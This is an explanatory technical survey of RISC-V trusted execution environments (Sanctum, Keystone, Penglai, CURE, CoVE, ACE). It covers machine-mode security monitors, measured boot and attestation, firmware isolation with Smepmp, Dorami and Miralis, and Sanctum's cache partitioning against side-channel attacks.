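# RISC-V Enclaves and Confidential Virtual Machines: Sanctum, Keystone, Penglai, CURE, CoVE and ACE

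## Enclaves and the RISC-V privilege modes

RISC-V is an open instruction set architecture, a public specification of the instructions and registers through which software controls a processor. Anyone may build chips that implement it. An enclave is an execution environment isolated so that the operating system and other software on the same machine cannot read or change its memory. Research groups and companies have built enclaves on RISC-V since 2016, in large part because it is open. Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* that researchers who want to examine the security hardware of x86 or Arm processors have to reverse-engineer it, whereas RISC-V designers often work in public.

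Enclaves address a security problem with rented servers. A customer's program runs on top of the provider's operating system, and usually on top of a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. Both can read any byte of the program's memory, and so can an administrator who controls them. Encrypting the disk and network traffic does not prevent this, because the program must decrypt its data to compute on it.

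The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. Sahita, Patra and colleagues (2023) complain in *CoVE* that on an ordinary rented machine, the tenant's TCB includes every component of the platform and the people who operate it. In *Sanctum*, Costan, Lebedev and Devadas (2016) put Linux at over 17 million lines of code and the Xen hypervisor at 150,000, and counted more than 100 new vulnerabilities in Linux and more than 40 in Xen in each year from 2012 to 2014. The best-known formal proof of a kernel at the time, for seL4, had taken 20 person-years to cover 9,000 lines. Costan and colleagues concluded that a prudent designer leaves both the operating system and the hypervisor out of the TCB and relies on the processor for isolation.

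A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the hardware and software that create enclaves and prove their state to outsiders. The proof, called an attestation, is a signed report of what code is running, which the tenant checks before sending any secrets. A TEE is meant to keep the enclave's data confidential and to prevent outsiders from altering its data or code, but it does not protect against vulnerabilities in the enclave's own code.

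### Privilege modes and traps

RISC-V calls a hardware thread a hart. At any moment, a hart is in one of three privilege modes. Applications run in user mode (U-mode), the operating system's kernel runs in supervisor mode (S-mode), and the lowest layer of firmware runs in machine mode (M-mode). M-mode is the only mode with "unfettered access to the whole machine" and the only one that RISC-V's privileged specification requires. A simple embedded controller may have only M-mode, while a chip meant for Linux has all three.

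A hart normally moves from a less privileged mode to a more privileged one through a trap. An application can trigger a trap with the ECALL instruction, for instance to open a file. Interrupts from a timer or device also cause traps, as do attempts by software to do something its mode forbids. Each time, the hardware records where the program was, switches mode and jumps to a handler at an address that more privileged software set beforehand. The program cannot choose this address, so a trap gives it only controlled access to the more privileged mode. When the handler returns, the program resumes at or after the instruction that trapped.

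By default, all traps go to M-mode. M-mode software usually delegates the routine ones to the operating system by setting bits in two registers, since sending every page fault through the firmware would be slow. It can handle any exception itself instead of delegating it.

On RISC-V, machine mode (M-mode) is a programmable layer beneath the operating system. *Keystone* (Lee, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, 2019) bases its design on three properties of M-mode. The platform's provider can program it. It controls which exceptions and interrupts the lower modes receive, and therefore whether they get processor time. It can also use physical memory protection (PMP) registers to restrict access to memory, for the operating system as well as for applications. Intel's SGX, the best-known enclave system on x86, implements comparable functions in microcode that only Intel can change.

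If a hostile kernel executes a load from an address inside an enclave's memory, the hart checks the physical address against the rules that M-mode has set. Those rules give S-mode no permission there, so the load traps without returning data. An attempt by the kernel to rewrite the rules also traps, because only M-mode can write to the registers that hold them.

All this makes M-mode software the most sensitive code on the machine. A bug in it can expose every enclave at once, so designers try to keep it small. The specification also allows a debug mode, for testing chips, that has even more access than M-mode. A machine that hosts enclaves has to keep attackers out of debug mode too.

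### Page tables, in one stage and in two

Each program uses its own virtual addresses, which the hart translates to physical addresses using a page table, a structure in memory that the operating system writes. Memory is divided into pages, typically of 4,096 bytes. For each virtual page, the table gives the physical page that holds its contents and whether the program may read, write or execute it. The position within the page stays the same. For example, if a program loads from virtual address 0x5A10, the hart looks up virtual page 0x5, finds physical page 0x83, and reads from physical address 0x83A10. A small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), keeps recent translations so that the hart does not have to read the page table for every access.

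The operating system keeps programs apart by leaving one program's pages out of another's page table. Page tables give no protection against the operating system itself, which can add any page to its own table. An enclave therefore needs either a check after address translation that the operating system does not control, or page tables that a more trusted component has inspected.

Virtual machines add a second address translation. Under RISC-V's *"H" Extension for Hypervisor Support, Version 1.0*, S-mode becomes hypervisor-extended supervisor mode (HS-mode), where the hypervisor runs. A guest operating system, meaning one inside a virtual machine, runs in the less privileged virtual supervisor mode (VS-mode), and its applications run in virtual user mode (VU-mode). The guest can be an unmodified operating system. It writes page tables as usual, but the physical addresses in them are guest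 physical addresses, which the hart translates again using a second set of tables that the hypervisor writes. The first translation is the VS-stage and the second is the guest stage, or G-stage.

To continue the example, the guest's table translates 0x5A10 to guest physical address 0x83A10. If the hypervisor's table maps guest page 0x83 to real page 0x2F1, the hart reads from 0x2F1A10. The guest's page tables are also stored at guest physical addresses, so the hart also needs a G-stage translation each time it reads one of them. PMP applies to the final address, whether or not a guest is running.

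(Some papers describe the hypervisor as running in a separate "H-mode" between M-mode and S-mode. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, do so. In the current specification HS-mode is an extended S-mode, and the encoding between S and M stands reserved.)

The hypervisor uses the G-stage to confine the guest. A hypervisor that writes the G-stage tables can also map a guest's pages for its own use, just as an operating system can with a process's pages. To keep secrets from its hypervisor, a virtual machine therefore needs trusted software to manage those tables, a further check on the addresses they produce, or both.

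### Devices that reach memory by themselves

A hart's page tables and PMP registers check only the memory accesses that the hart makes. Network cards, disks and accelerators also read and write main memory directly, because having the processor copy large amounts of data into a device's memory is impractical. This direct memory access (DMA) bypasses the hart's checks, so it can reach memory that those checks are meant to protect. Costan and colleagues describe attacks on Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, a predecessor of SGX, in which a malicious operating system used a network card to read data from a protected virtual machine. Intel then changed the memory controller to block such transfers.

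The general remedy is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates and checks the memory accesses that devices make. RISC-V's IOMMU specification warns that without one a device could access any memory, through a hardware bug, a driver bug or malice. With one, an access goes through these steps:

1. The device issues a read or write with an address and an identifier. On PCI Express, the usual connection for accelerators, the identifier combines the device's bus, device and function numbers.
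2. The IOMMU uses the identifier to find the device context, a record that says which page tables apply to this device.
3. It translates the address in up to two stages, with tables in the same format as the hart's, and refuses the access if the tables do not permit it.

A hypervisor can assign a whole device to one guest by giving the device a second-stage table that covers only that guest's memory. Software can also turn off either translation stage for a device. If both are off, the device uses physical addresses directly, and the IOMMU's page tables don't limit which memory it can access.

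An IOMMU has the same weakness as page tables. In a conventional system, the operating system or hypervisor supplies the IOMMU's tables, so the IOMMU protects that software from devices but leaves an enclave exposed to both the software and the devices. An enclave design must put some part of the device path under trusted control.

### Which adversaries a design covers

The six main RISC-V designs (Sanctum, Keystone, Penglai, CURE, CoVE and ACE) all aim to defend against other programs on the machine and a hostile operating system or hypervisor. The attacker may also start its own enclaves. The designs do not promise availability. An operating system can always switch off the machine or refuse to run an enclave, and the papers on Sanctum, Keystone, CURE and CoVE all exclude such attacks from their threat models. The six threat models otherwise differ considerably.

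Sanctum guards against malicious devices by having the memory controller drop any DMA transfer outside one permitted range. In *CURE*, Bahmani, Brasser and colleagues (2020) assume an attacker who can take over a peripheral through software, but not one who plugs in a malicious peripheral. They note that Keystone would need additional hardware to support peripherals that use DMA. This limitation matters very much for a program that depends on an accelerator, though it may hardly matter for one that computes only on the processor.

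An attacker can use a shared cache to learn which addresses an enclave accesses, without reading the enclave's memory. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and harts commonly share the largest one. The attacker fills part of this cache with its own data, lets the enclave run, and then times its own accesses to that data. Slow accesses show which parts of the cache the enclave used, and therefore roughly which addresses. Researchers have recovered encryption keys this way. An operating system can get similar but coarser information by recording which pages cause faults.

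Sanctum treats both leaks as central but leaves out attacks that measure contention for memory bandwidth. CURE covers both leaks and adds attacks on speculative execution, in which a processor does work ahead of time on a guess and may later discard it. Keystone offers a cache defence on hardware with a suitable cache controller. It had no meaningful protection against speculative attacks, and Lee and colleagues advised users to avoid processors that execute instructions out of order. Fast server processors do this, so the advice rules out much of the hardware a cloud tenant would want to use.

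An attacker with physical access can attach a probe to the memory bus or tamper with the memory chips. This matters to a tenant who distrusts the provider, because the provider's staff can open the case. Sanctum and CURE exclude physical attacks from their threat models, while Keystone offers memory encryption as an option. In *Scalable Memory Protection in the PENGLAI Enclave*, Feng, Lu and colleagues report a prototype that encrypts up to 512 GB of memory and checks its integrity.

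The CoVE paper describes two grades of physical adversary, from someone with a bus probe to someone with a scanning electron microscope, but makes cryptographic protection of memory optional for platforms. RISC-V's later guidance, *Implementing Application Processor TEEs using RISC-V Supervisor Domains* (Sahita, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025), also treats memory encryption as platform-specific and outside the scope of the instruction set. Two machines could therefore both support CoVE but offer quite different protection against physical attacks by their owner.

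### The six designs

The designs also differ in how much software they put inside the boundary. Enclosing a single process keeps the TCB small, but developers have to adapt their programs and correctly identify which parts are sensitive. Keystone puts a small S-mode runtime inside the enclave with the application to manage memory and handle system calls. Enclosing a whole virtual machine lets most existing software run unchanged, but adds a complete guest operating system to the TCB.

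The years in the table are those of conference publication for the first four designs; preprints of Keystone and CURE appeared a year earlier.

| Design | Who built it | What it isolates | Hardware it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctum (2016) | Costan and colleagues, MIT | A process | Adds circuits that rearrange cache addresses, check page-table entries and filter DMA |
| Keystone (2020) | Lee and colleagues, UC Berkeley | A runtime plus a process | None in the core or memory controller; uses standard PMP |
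| Penglai (2021) | Feng and colleagues, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | A process, typically a short-lived cloud function | Adds protection for page-table pages and an integrity tree over memory |
| CURE (2021) | Bahmani and colleagues, TU Darmstadt | A process, a runtime with or without a process, or part of the firmware | Modifies the cores, system bus and shared cache |
| CoVE (2023 onward) | Rivos engineers in the 2023 paper; now a RISC-V draft | A virtual machine | Needs the hypervisor extension and a new table that controls access to each page of memory |
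| ACE (2023 onward) | IBM Research | A virtual machine | None specific to ACE in the account by Wilde and colleagues; uses the hypervisor extension and PMP |

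## What the machine-mode security monitor does

A security monitor is a small trusted program that creates enclaves and sets the hardware's isolation rules. On RISC-V, it runs in M-mode. The operating system still does most of the work of running the machine, including deciding how much memory an enclave gets and when it runs. The monitor checks each decision and either writes it into the hardware's registers or rejects it.

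Checking takes much less code than managing. *Sanctorum* (Lebedev, Hogan and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor of 5,785 lines for MIT's Sanctum processor. Much of that is a hash function, standard library routines and code for booting an operating system. Of the remainder, 1,011 lines would carry over to other processors.

Sanctorum generalises the monitor that Costan and colleagues wrote for Sanctum in 2016. It treats the machine as a set of resources, such as harts and regions of memory. Each resource has a single owner, which can be the operating system, an enclave or the monitor. Sanctorum can run on any processor that isolates the owners from one another, restricts DMA, reserves its highest privilege for the monitor and supplies keys and random numbers. The two monitors offer nearly the same calls, so the life cycle of one enclave shows how both work.

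### From free memory to a sealed enclave

Sanctum divides main memory into 64 regions of 32 MB. To give up a region for an enclave, the operating system first asks the monitor to block the region. Any new address translation that leads there then causes a page fault, but the harts may still hold old translations in their TLBs. If the monitor reassigned the region at once, the operating system could use one of these to read the enclave's memory. The monitor therefore frees the region only after the operating system has flushed the TLBs.

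The monitor verifies the flush with a counter that Costan and colleagues call the block clock. Blocking a region increments the counter, and the monitor stores the new value with the region. Whenever a hart flushes its TLB, the monitor stores the current value for that hart. Suppose that blocking a region moves the counter from 6 to 7. If the stored value is then 7 for three harts and 6 for the fourth, the fourth may still hold a stale translation, so the monitor refuses to free the region.

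Next, the operating system asks the monitor to create the enclave and offers pages for the enclave's metadata, which include its state, its hash and space for saved registers. The monitor checks that these pages are free, because otherwise the operating system could make it overwrite another enclave's records. The pages must also be in regions reserved for metadata. If they were in the enclave's own regions, the operating system could probe the parts of the cache that the enclave uses by making monitor calls that access those pages.

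The operating system then calls the monitor to assign free regions to the enclave, fill in its page tables, copy in code and data, and set up threads. For each page, the monitor checks that the physical page belongs to the enclave and that its address is higher than that of the last page mapped. Requiring ascending addresses ensures, with one comparison per page, that no two virtual pages share a physical page. If two did, a write to one would silently change the other, and the enclave's contents would no longer match its hash.

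Each loading operation extends a SHA-3 hash, and the final value is the enclave's measurement. The measurement covers the enclave's contents, virtual addresses and configuration, but not its physical addresses, so the same program gets the same measurement wherever the operating system places it in memory. The monitor does not check whether the program is genuine, so the operating system can load a modified one. The measurement will then differ, and a remote party that checks it will withhold its secrets. The operating system can also read everything it loads, so developers have to keep secrets out of the initial image and deliver them later.

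One more call seals the enclave. The monitor finalises the measurement and then rejects any further requests from the operating system to load content into the enclave. Without this step, an attacker could have a legitimate program measured and add malicious code afterwards.

Attackers could also try to exploit timing between harts, for instance by making calls from two harts at once to assign the same region to two enclaves. To prevent this, the monitor locks the records that each call needs. If another call already holds one of the locks, the new call fails and the caller has to try again.

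### Entry, interruption and destruction

The host application runs the enclave by calling the monitor to enter one of the enclave's threads. The monitor checks that the thread is ready and not already running on another hart. It then gives this hart access to the enclave's memory and starts the thread at the address in its metadata. The caller cannot choose another address, such as one just past a password check. The enclave runs in U-mode, so a malicious enclave has no more power over the operating system than an ordinary application. The enclave requests system calls through its host application.

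When a timer or device interrupts the enclave, the monitor receives the interrupt first. Before passing it to the operating system, the monitor saves the registers in the metadata, zeroes them, flushes the hart's private caches and TLB, and withdraws access to the enclave's memory. Zeroing the registers keeps the operating system from reading a key left in them. Withdrawing access stops an attack that Lebedev and colleagues describe, in which the operating system sends an interrupt so that its own handler starts with the enclave's permissions. Page faults in the enclave's private address range go to a handler inside the enclave, so the operating system does not learn which page caused them.

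After an interrupt, the host application re-enters the enclave at the normal address rather than at the interrupted instruction. The enclave's start-up code then finds the saved registers and calls the monitor to restore them. This lets the enclave detect interruptions, so a thread whose work depends on timing can stop. If another interrupt arrives before the restore, the monitor keeps the original saved registers instead of overwriting them with the start-up code's registers.

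The operating system can delete an enclave once none of its threads is running. The monitor then blocks all the enclave's resources and cleans them before reuse, so the next owner cannot read leftover secrets. The operating system cannot take a single region from a live enclave, because the resulting faults would show which memory the enclave was using. It can either request that the enclave release a region or delete the whole enclave. A provider that runs short of memory may therefore have to delete an enclave and lose hours of a tenant's work.

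### Measured boot and the monitor's key

None of these checks helps if the machine's owner starts it with a doctored monitor. Measured boot lets a remote party detect this. In the design of Lebedev, Hogan and Devadas (2018), in *Secure Boot and Remote Attestation in the Sanctum Processor*, the hardware root of trust is a program in read-only memory on the chip. After every reset, it goes through these steps:

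1. It copies the monitor from flash storage into main memory and computes the hash H = SHA3(monitor).
2. It obtains the chip's secret key, D.
3. It computes SHA3(D, H) and uses the result as the seed for the monitor's own key pair. The private key can sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures.
4. It signs H and the monitor's public key with D. This signature is the monitor's certificate.
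5. It erases D and its working memory, and jumps to the monitor.

The boot program does not refuse to start a doctored monitor. However, changing even one byte of the monitor changes H, so the doctored monitor gets a different key and a certificate that shows the wrong hash. The hash function is one-way, so a malicious monitor cannot work back from its own seed to D or calculate the honest monitor's key. The honest monitor, meanwhile, gets the same key at every boot. (In the 2016 design, the boot program instead generated a random key pair the first time a monitor ran, and the monitor kept the private key encrypted in flash storage.)

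Lebedev and colleagues derive D from a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on small manufacturing variations, because a manufacturer that wrote D into each chip could keep a copy. Their circuit compares the speeds of pairs of oscillators to produce a string e of 256 or 512 bits. A few bits differ each time, so the chip needs a way to correct errors.

On first use, the chip picks a random 128-bit secret, s, and publishes b = As + e, where A is a fixed public matrix and all arithmetic is modulo 2. At each later boot it measures the oscillators again, selects 128 of the most reliable bits and solves the corresponding 128 equations for s. Only about 29% of these sets of equations have a unique solution, so the chip tries 3.5 sets on average. It then derives D from s. The scheme relies on the assumption that outsiders, who know A and b but not e, cannot feasibly find s.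 The manufacturer sees only the public key that matches D, and signs that key.

The result is a chain of signatures. The manufacturer's key signs the chip's public key, the chip's key signs the monitor's hash and public key, and the monitor's key signs the enclave's measurement. The remote party needs only the manufacturer's public key and the hashes it expects.

### One attestation, message by message

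A special signing enclave, with the same protection as any other enclave, signs attestations instead of the monitor. An operating system could use the shared cache to observe the monitor's memory accesses, and a signing algorithm's accesses may depend on the key. Costan and colleagues therefore ruled out all cryptography with secret keys in the monitor once the operating system has booted. The monitor holds the signing enclave's expected measurement and releases the private key only to that enclave.

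Enclaves exchange messages through mailboxes in the monitor's memory. The recipient first specifies which enclave it will accept a message from, and the monitor labels the message with the sender's measurement. The signing enclave therefore does not have to rely on another enclave's self-reported identity.

Suppose a hospital wants to send an enclave the key to encrypted patient records. The exchange below combines the mailboxes and random challenge from *Sanctorum* with the signed key exchange from the secure-boot paper.

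1. The hospital picks a secret number x and sends the enclave a prime p, a number g, the value gˣ mod p and a fresh random number called a nonce.
2. The enclave picks its own secret number y. It computes gʸ mod p and a shared key, k = (gˣ)ʸ mod p.
3. The enclave sends the nonce and the key-exchange values to the signing enclave's mailbox.
4. The signing enclave obtains the monitor's private key. It signs these values together with the measurement that the monitor supplied, and returns the signature through a mailbox.
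5. The enclave sends the hospital gʸ mod p, the signature, and the certificates of the monitor and the chip.
6. The hospital checks the certificates back to the manufacturer. It compares the hashes of the monitor and the enclave with the ones it expects, and checks that the signed nonce and key-exchange values match this conversation.
7. If everything matches, the hospital computes the same key as k = (gʸ)ˣ mod p, encrypts the records' key with it, and sends the result.

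The operating system carries all these messages but cannot calculate k from them. If it replays an old attestation, the nonce will be wrong. It could try to agree on one key with the hospital and another with the enclave, then pass messages between them. The signature would reveal this because the enclave's key-exchange values would differ from the hospital's.

The hospital can also refuse any monitor with a known vulnerability, since the certificate shows which version booted. However, the attestation describes only the enclave's initial state, so the measurement stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the enclave.

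### Readable software or sealed microcode

Intel's SGX relies instead on microcode, the processor's built-in instruction sequences. Costan and colleagues analysed SGX and concluded that nobody outside Intel could tell whether it was secure, because the public documentation omitted too much. They wrote Sanctum's monitor mostly in portable C++ and published it as open source so that researchers could examine it once and use it on different processors. The chip's owner can also patch or replace the monitor without waiting for the manufacturer.

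The argument about replacement holds up fairly well. Intel can update its microcode too, but on Sanctum anyone can write a new monitor, and measured boot gives it a new key without endangering other monitors' keys. Remote parties then have to add the new monitor's hash to the list they accept. The exception is the boot program in read-only memory, which nobody can patch on an existing chip, so the design has to assume it has no bugs.

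Being able to read the monitor's code does not guarantee that the code is correct. Sanctorum follows a formally verified specification, but Lebedev and colleagues did not verify the code itself. They also trust the hardware unconditionally, although readers cannot inspect the finished silicon.

A more serious objection is that on most real machines, the monitor shares M-mode with firmware that starts the machine, handles timers and hides differences between boards from the operating system. OpenSBI is the most common. Kuhne, Volos and Shinde (2025), in *Dorami*, counted 23,942 lines of code in one version, including plug-ins from eight vendors. In a sample from the OpenSBI mailing list, they found reports and fixes for buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and missing checks. With Keystone's monitor added, the trusted M-mode software came to 31,751 lines, about three-quarters of them OpenSBI.

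A malicious operating system or enclave could call a firmware service and exploit a buffer overflow in it. The attacker's code would then have M-mode's full access to every enclave, even if the monitor itself had no bugs. Measured boot does not prevent this, because a hash identifies the firmware without showing whether it has bugs.

Outsiders often cannot read the firmware either, because vendors supply it only as a binary, according to *The Design and Implementation of a Virtual Firmware Monitor* (Castes, Costa and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites one Arm server processor whose firmware exceeds a million lines of C. The case for readable software is therefore much stronger for Sanctum's research prototype, whose monitor does not depend on separate firmware, than for a commercial board.

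### Restricting M-mode with Smepmp

One response is to limit what M-mode software can access. Ordinary PMP rules do this poorly because an unlocked rule restricts only S-mode and U-mode, while a locked rule restricts every mode until the next reset. Neither kind of rule can let an enclave access a region while blocking the firmware from it.

An extension called Smepmp makes this possible. RISC-V International ratified it in December 2021, according to RISC-V's *Smepmp Extension* (2024). It adds a register with three main settings:

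- Machine Mode Lockdown makes each rule apply either to M-mode or to the less privileged modes, except for regions that software explicitly marks as shared. M-mode can no longer read or execute memory that belongs to the other modes. It also cannot gain new regions of executable code.
- Machine-Mode Allowlist Policy denies M-mode any memory that no rule covers.
- Rule Locking Bypass allows changes to locked rules, and is meant for debugging and the boot process.

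With the first two settings on, an attacker can no longer trick buggy firmware into reading an enclave's memory directly or running code from ordinary memory. But the hardware still doesn't separate the monitor from the firmware, so an attacker who takes control of the firmware can use its M-mode privileges to get around these restrictions. The rationale in RISC-V's *"Smepmp" Extension for PMP Enhancements for memory access and execution prevention* excludes this attack from its threat model, which "assumes buggy software in M-mode, not compromised software".

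Smepmp alone is therefore only a partial solution, and the chip has to implement it. The open-source Ibex core does, according to *Physical Memory Protection (PMP)*, but Kuhne and colleagues could not obtain a production board that did.

### Separating the monitor from the firmware

Dorami uses Smepmp to divide M-mode into two compartments, one for the monitor and one for the firmware. Every trap into M-mode goes to the monitor first. When the operating system requests a firmware service, the monitor changes the PMP settings to make the firmware's memory accessible and its own inaccessible, then starts the firmware.

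Both compartments still run in M-mode, so the firmware could change the settings back. To prevent this, the boot loader scans the firmware for instructions that write to the PMP registers or change the address of the trap handler. If it finds any that Dorami does not allow, it does not start the firmware. The firmware cannot modify its own code or execute its data, so one scan per boot is enough.

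Returning to the monitor is harder because it requires changing the PMP settings. Kuhne and colleagues allow the firmware a single instruction for this, at the end of its code. The instruction writes zero to the register that holds the first eight rules, which removes the firmware's access to its own memory. The next instruction in memory belongs to a small piece of monitor code, which a ninth rule keeps accessible, and this code restores the monitor's access. If the firmware misuses the instruction that writes zero, it only removes its own access.

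Dorami changes M-mode rules at every switch, which the specification allows only while Rule Locking Bypass is on. RISC-V advises against leaving it on after boot, because a few malicious instructions could then remove any restriction. Dorami's security therefore depends heavily on the scan and on careful switching.

The separation cuts the trusted code from 31,751 lines to 10,657. A call from the operating system to the firmware takes about four times as long, but these calls are rare enough that most processor benchmarks slowed by less than 1%. A web server in an enclave handled 13% fewer requests per second for small files and 0.45% fewer for 1 MB files. A database test slowed by 5%. Kuhne and colleagues took these measurements on a board without Smepmp, so the switching code ran but its rules did not restrict M-mode. They tested the isolation on an emulator and on programmable chips.

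Dorami also needs modified firmware, which a vendor may not provide. Castes and colleagues avoid this requirement with Miralis, a virtual firmware monitor of about 6,200 lines that runs the vendor's firmware in U-mode. When the firmware tries to execute a privileged instruction, the hart traps to Miralis, which carries out the instruction on a private copy of the machine's registers. Real PMP rules keep the firmware out of protected memory. Miralis needs no Smepmp and ran unmodified firmware on two commercial boards. On a third, the team had no source code for the firmware and extracted it from flash storage.

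Emulation is slow. A firmware call through Miralis takes about 7,000 cycles, or 5 microseconds, on one of the boards. But five simple operations, such as reading the time, caused 99.98% of the traps to firmware while Linux booted on that board. Miralis handles these operations itself, and with this shortcut the team measured no slowdown in its application benchmarks. Without it, response times for the Memcached data store doubled, and one Redis database test had an overhead of 259%. Newer processors that handle the time and timer operations in hardware should not need the shortcut.

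The team also rewrote Keystone's monitor as a module for Miralis, but without attestation. Enclaves using this module ran about 1% slower than ordinary programs. Automated checks against the official RISC-V model covered 43% of Miralis' code and helped the team find 21 bugs during development. One bug let the firmware overwrite PMP settings outside its share. Even a few thousand lines of readable code can contain a bug that breaks isolation, but readable code can be checked this way.

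Neither system is a complete solution. Both still trust the first boot stage, which runs in M-mode before the separation exists. The Miralis project's website, *RISC-V Virtual Firmware Monitor*, carries an undated notice that the software is not ready for production. The boards in the Miralis experiments also had no hardware filter for DMA. Miralis can block the firmware from using DMA devices, but the operating system needs them, and on these boards a hostile operating system could use them to attack Miralis' own memory.

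## Sanctum's isolation of memory and shared cache

Sanctum's monitor records who owns each region of memory but, as M-mode software, it cannot inspect every load and store. Costan and colleagues added circuits to do this, placing them between the standard parts of an existing core to avoid redesigning those parts. The circuits block direct reads of an enclave's memory. They also prevent indirect leaks through page faults and contention for the shared cache, both of which Intel left out of SGX's threat model.

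### Leaks through page faults and the cache

An operating system that controls a program's page tables can mark all its pages as absent. Whenever the program touches one, the hart traps, and the operating system records the page, restores it and lets the program continue. If the program calls one function when a bit of a secret key is 0 and another function on a different page when the bit is 1, the sequence of faults reveals the key. A version of this attack that is harder to detect needs no faults. The hardware sets "accessed" and "dirty" bits in a page-table entry when a program reads or writes the page, and the operating system can read those bits.

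Cache timing attacks reveal which cache line, typically 64 bytes, a program accessed, and they require no special privilege. Costan and colleagues cite one that ran as JavaScript in a web page. *Side-Channel Attacks on RISC-V Processors* (2021) reports a working timing attack from one core to another on a high-performance RISC-V processor.

### Regions that never share a cache set

A typical last-level cache, shared by all harts, is divided into sets that each hold a fixed number of lines. Certain bits of a physical address determine which set can hold its line. When a set is full, a new line evicts an old one. Two programs can therefore evict each other's lines only if their addresses map to the same set.

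Costan and colleagues explain their scheme with a toy machine that has 256 KB of memory, 4,096-byte pages and a cache of 512 sets. Bits 0 to 5 of an address give the position within a cache line, and bits 6 to 14 give the set. Address translation leaves bits 0 to 11 unchanged and replaces the rest. Bits 12 to 14 therefore help select the set, and whoever writes the page tables controls them. Sanctum uses these three bits as the region number, which gives eight regions.

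Each page has 64 lines, numbered 0 to 63, so the set is 64 × region + line. Three addresses show the effect:

| Address | Region | Line within page | Cache set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x2A40 | 2 | 41 | 169 |
| 0xAA40 | 2 | 41 | 169 |
| 0x5A40 | 5 | 41 | 361 |

The first two addresses compete for set 169, but they belong to the same region and so to the same owner. Region 2 can use only sets 128 to 191, and region 5 only sets 320 to 383. An attacker who owns region 5 can't evict any of region 2's lines, however much data it loads, and region 2 never slows the attacker's accesses by evicting the attacker's lines.

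Under this arrangement, region 2 consists of every eighth page of memory. An operating system that owns four of the eight regions gets at most 16 KB of contiguous memory, but fast devices need large contiguous buffers for DMA. Sanctum solves this by rotating the bits of the page number before the address reaches the cache. With a rotation of three places, bits 15 to 17 select the region instead of bits 12 to 14. Region 2 becomes the contiguous 32 KB from 0x10000 to 0x17FFF, and four adjacent regions form a 128 KB block. Address 0x12A40 now maps to set 169. A second circuit reverses the rotation before the address reaches main memory. If the designer knows the amount of memory in advance, the rotation needs only different wiring and no logic gates.

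### Page tables, page walker and device filter

The cache scheme works only if software cannot use an address in a region that belongs to other software. Sanctum enforces this during address translation. Each enclave has a private range of virtual addresses, with its own page tables in its own memory, so the operating system cannot read the tables' accessed and dirty bits. The operating system's page tables translate addresses outside this range to the host application's memory, which the enclave uses for input and output.

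When a translation is missing from the TLB, a circuit called the page walker reads the page tables to find it. Sanctum first compares the virtual address with the private range and gives the walker the matching set of tables. It then checks every entry the walker fetches by looking up the entry's region number in a 64-bit map with one bit per region. The monitor maintains one map for the enclave's tables and another for the operating system's.

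If a hostile kernel adds an enclave's page to its own page table, the circuit finds that the bit for that region is 0 and marks the entry as invalid before the walker receives it. The kernel's access then causes a page fault. A further comparison rejects entries that point to the monitor's memory. Since only approved translations enter the TLB, ordinary loads and stores need no extra check. The monitor must therefore ensure that no stale TLB entries remain when a region changes owner.

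Sanctum's DMA filter checks the start and end of each transfer against a single permitted range that the monitor sets for the whole machine. The filter keeps devices away from enclaves, but it cannot assign a device to an enclave. Bahmani and colleagues count this lack of secure input and output among Sanctum's main weaknesses.

### What the simulations found

Costan and colleagues tested Sanctum in simulation, without making a chip. They modified the generator for Rocket, an open-source RISC-V core, to produce a four-core processor, and ran it in a cycle-accurate simulator with their own model of the caches. The simulated machine had an 8 MB last-level cache and 4 GB of memory divided into 64 regions. They ran 11 programs from the SPECINT 2006 benchmark suite one at a time, with the other three cores idle and a minimal kernel in place of Linux.

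With a quarter of the cache sets, most of the memory-intensive programs slowed by less than 3%, and programs that mainly compute hardly slowed. The exceptions were bzip2 and mcf, which depend on a very large cache. With an eighth of the sets, mcf slowed by 23%. Nearly all the slowdown came from the smaller share of cache. The extra checks in the page walker added less than 0.01%, even assuming each check took a full cycle.

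The comparison somewhat disadvantages Sanctum because the unprotected program had the whole cache to itself, which would rarely happen on a busy server. On the other hand, the simulation assumed unlimited memory bandwidth and left out the effects of a full operating system.

Sanctum adds little hardware, though the published figures disagree. Costan and colleagues give a total of 500 extra logic gates per core, or 0.78%, but their itemised list adds up to 1,450, which would be about 2.3%. The changes do not lower the clock speed.

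### Where Sanctum's protection stops

If 4 GB of memory is divided into 64 regions, each region is 64 MB, so an enclave that needs 1 MB still occupies 64 MB. The operating system needs at least one region and the monitor's records need another, which leaves room for at most 62 enclaves. Adding memory enlarges the regions without increasing their number, which depends on the address bits that select a cache set. A server with 1 TB and 64 regions would have to allocate memory in units of 16 GB.

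Sanctum also allocates cache and memory together, so a program that has little data but needs a lot of cache has to claim memory it will not use. Bahmani and colleagues object that the scheme dictates the memory layout of the entire operating system, and that the operating system cannot change this layout efficiently while running. This criticism seems fair for a cloud server, where tenants come and go, but less so for a machine that runs the same few enclaves all day.

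If an enclave outgrows its memory and moves pages to and from disk as needed, the operating system can observe which pages it requests. To hide this pattern, the enclave must move many pages at regular intervals, whether it needs them or not. Costan and colleagues estimate that this takes at least 12 milliseconds per page in each interval on a fast hard drive, and they designed Sanctum for enclaves that stay in memory.

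Sanctum does not defend against physical attacks. Its prototype uses a simple core that executes instructions in order and waits whenever data is missing from the cache. Faster processors keep executing instructions during the wait, which creates further ways for information to leak.

### MI6: enclaves on a speculative core

The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploit a speculative processor's predictions about which way a program will branch. Suppose an enclave function returns item *i* of a public array after checking that *i* is within bounds. The attacker calls it many times with valid values, so that the processor predicts that the check will pass, and then supplies an out-of-bounds value. The processor speculatively loads a secret byte from the enclave's memory. If the code then uses that byte as an index into a second array, in memory shared with the operating system, the processor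 also fetches a cache line whose address depends on the secret. The processor soon discards the results, but the line stays in the cache, and the attacker can find it by timing memory accesses.

Sanctum's region checks do not prevent this, because the enclave may legitimately access both its own memory and the shared memory. *MI6* (Bourgeat, Lebedev and colleagues, 2018) removes memory shared between enclaves and other software, and the monitor copies messages between them instead. The monitor runs without speculation because it can access all memory, so a misprediction could leak data from anywhere in memory.

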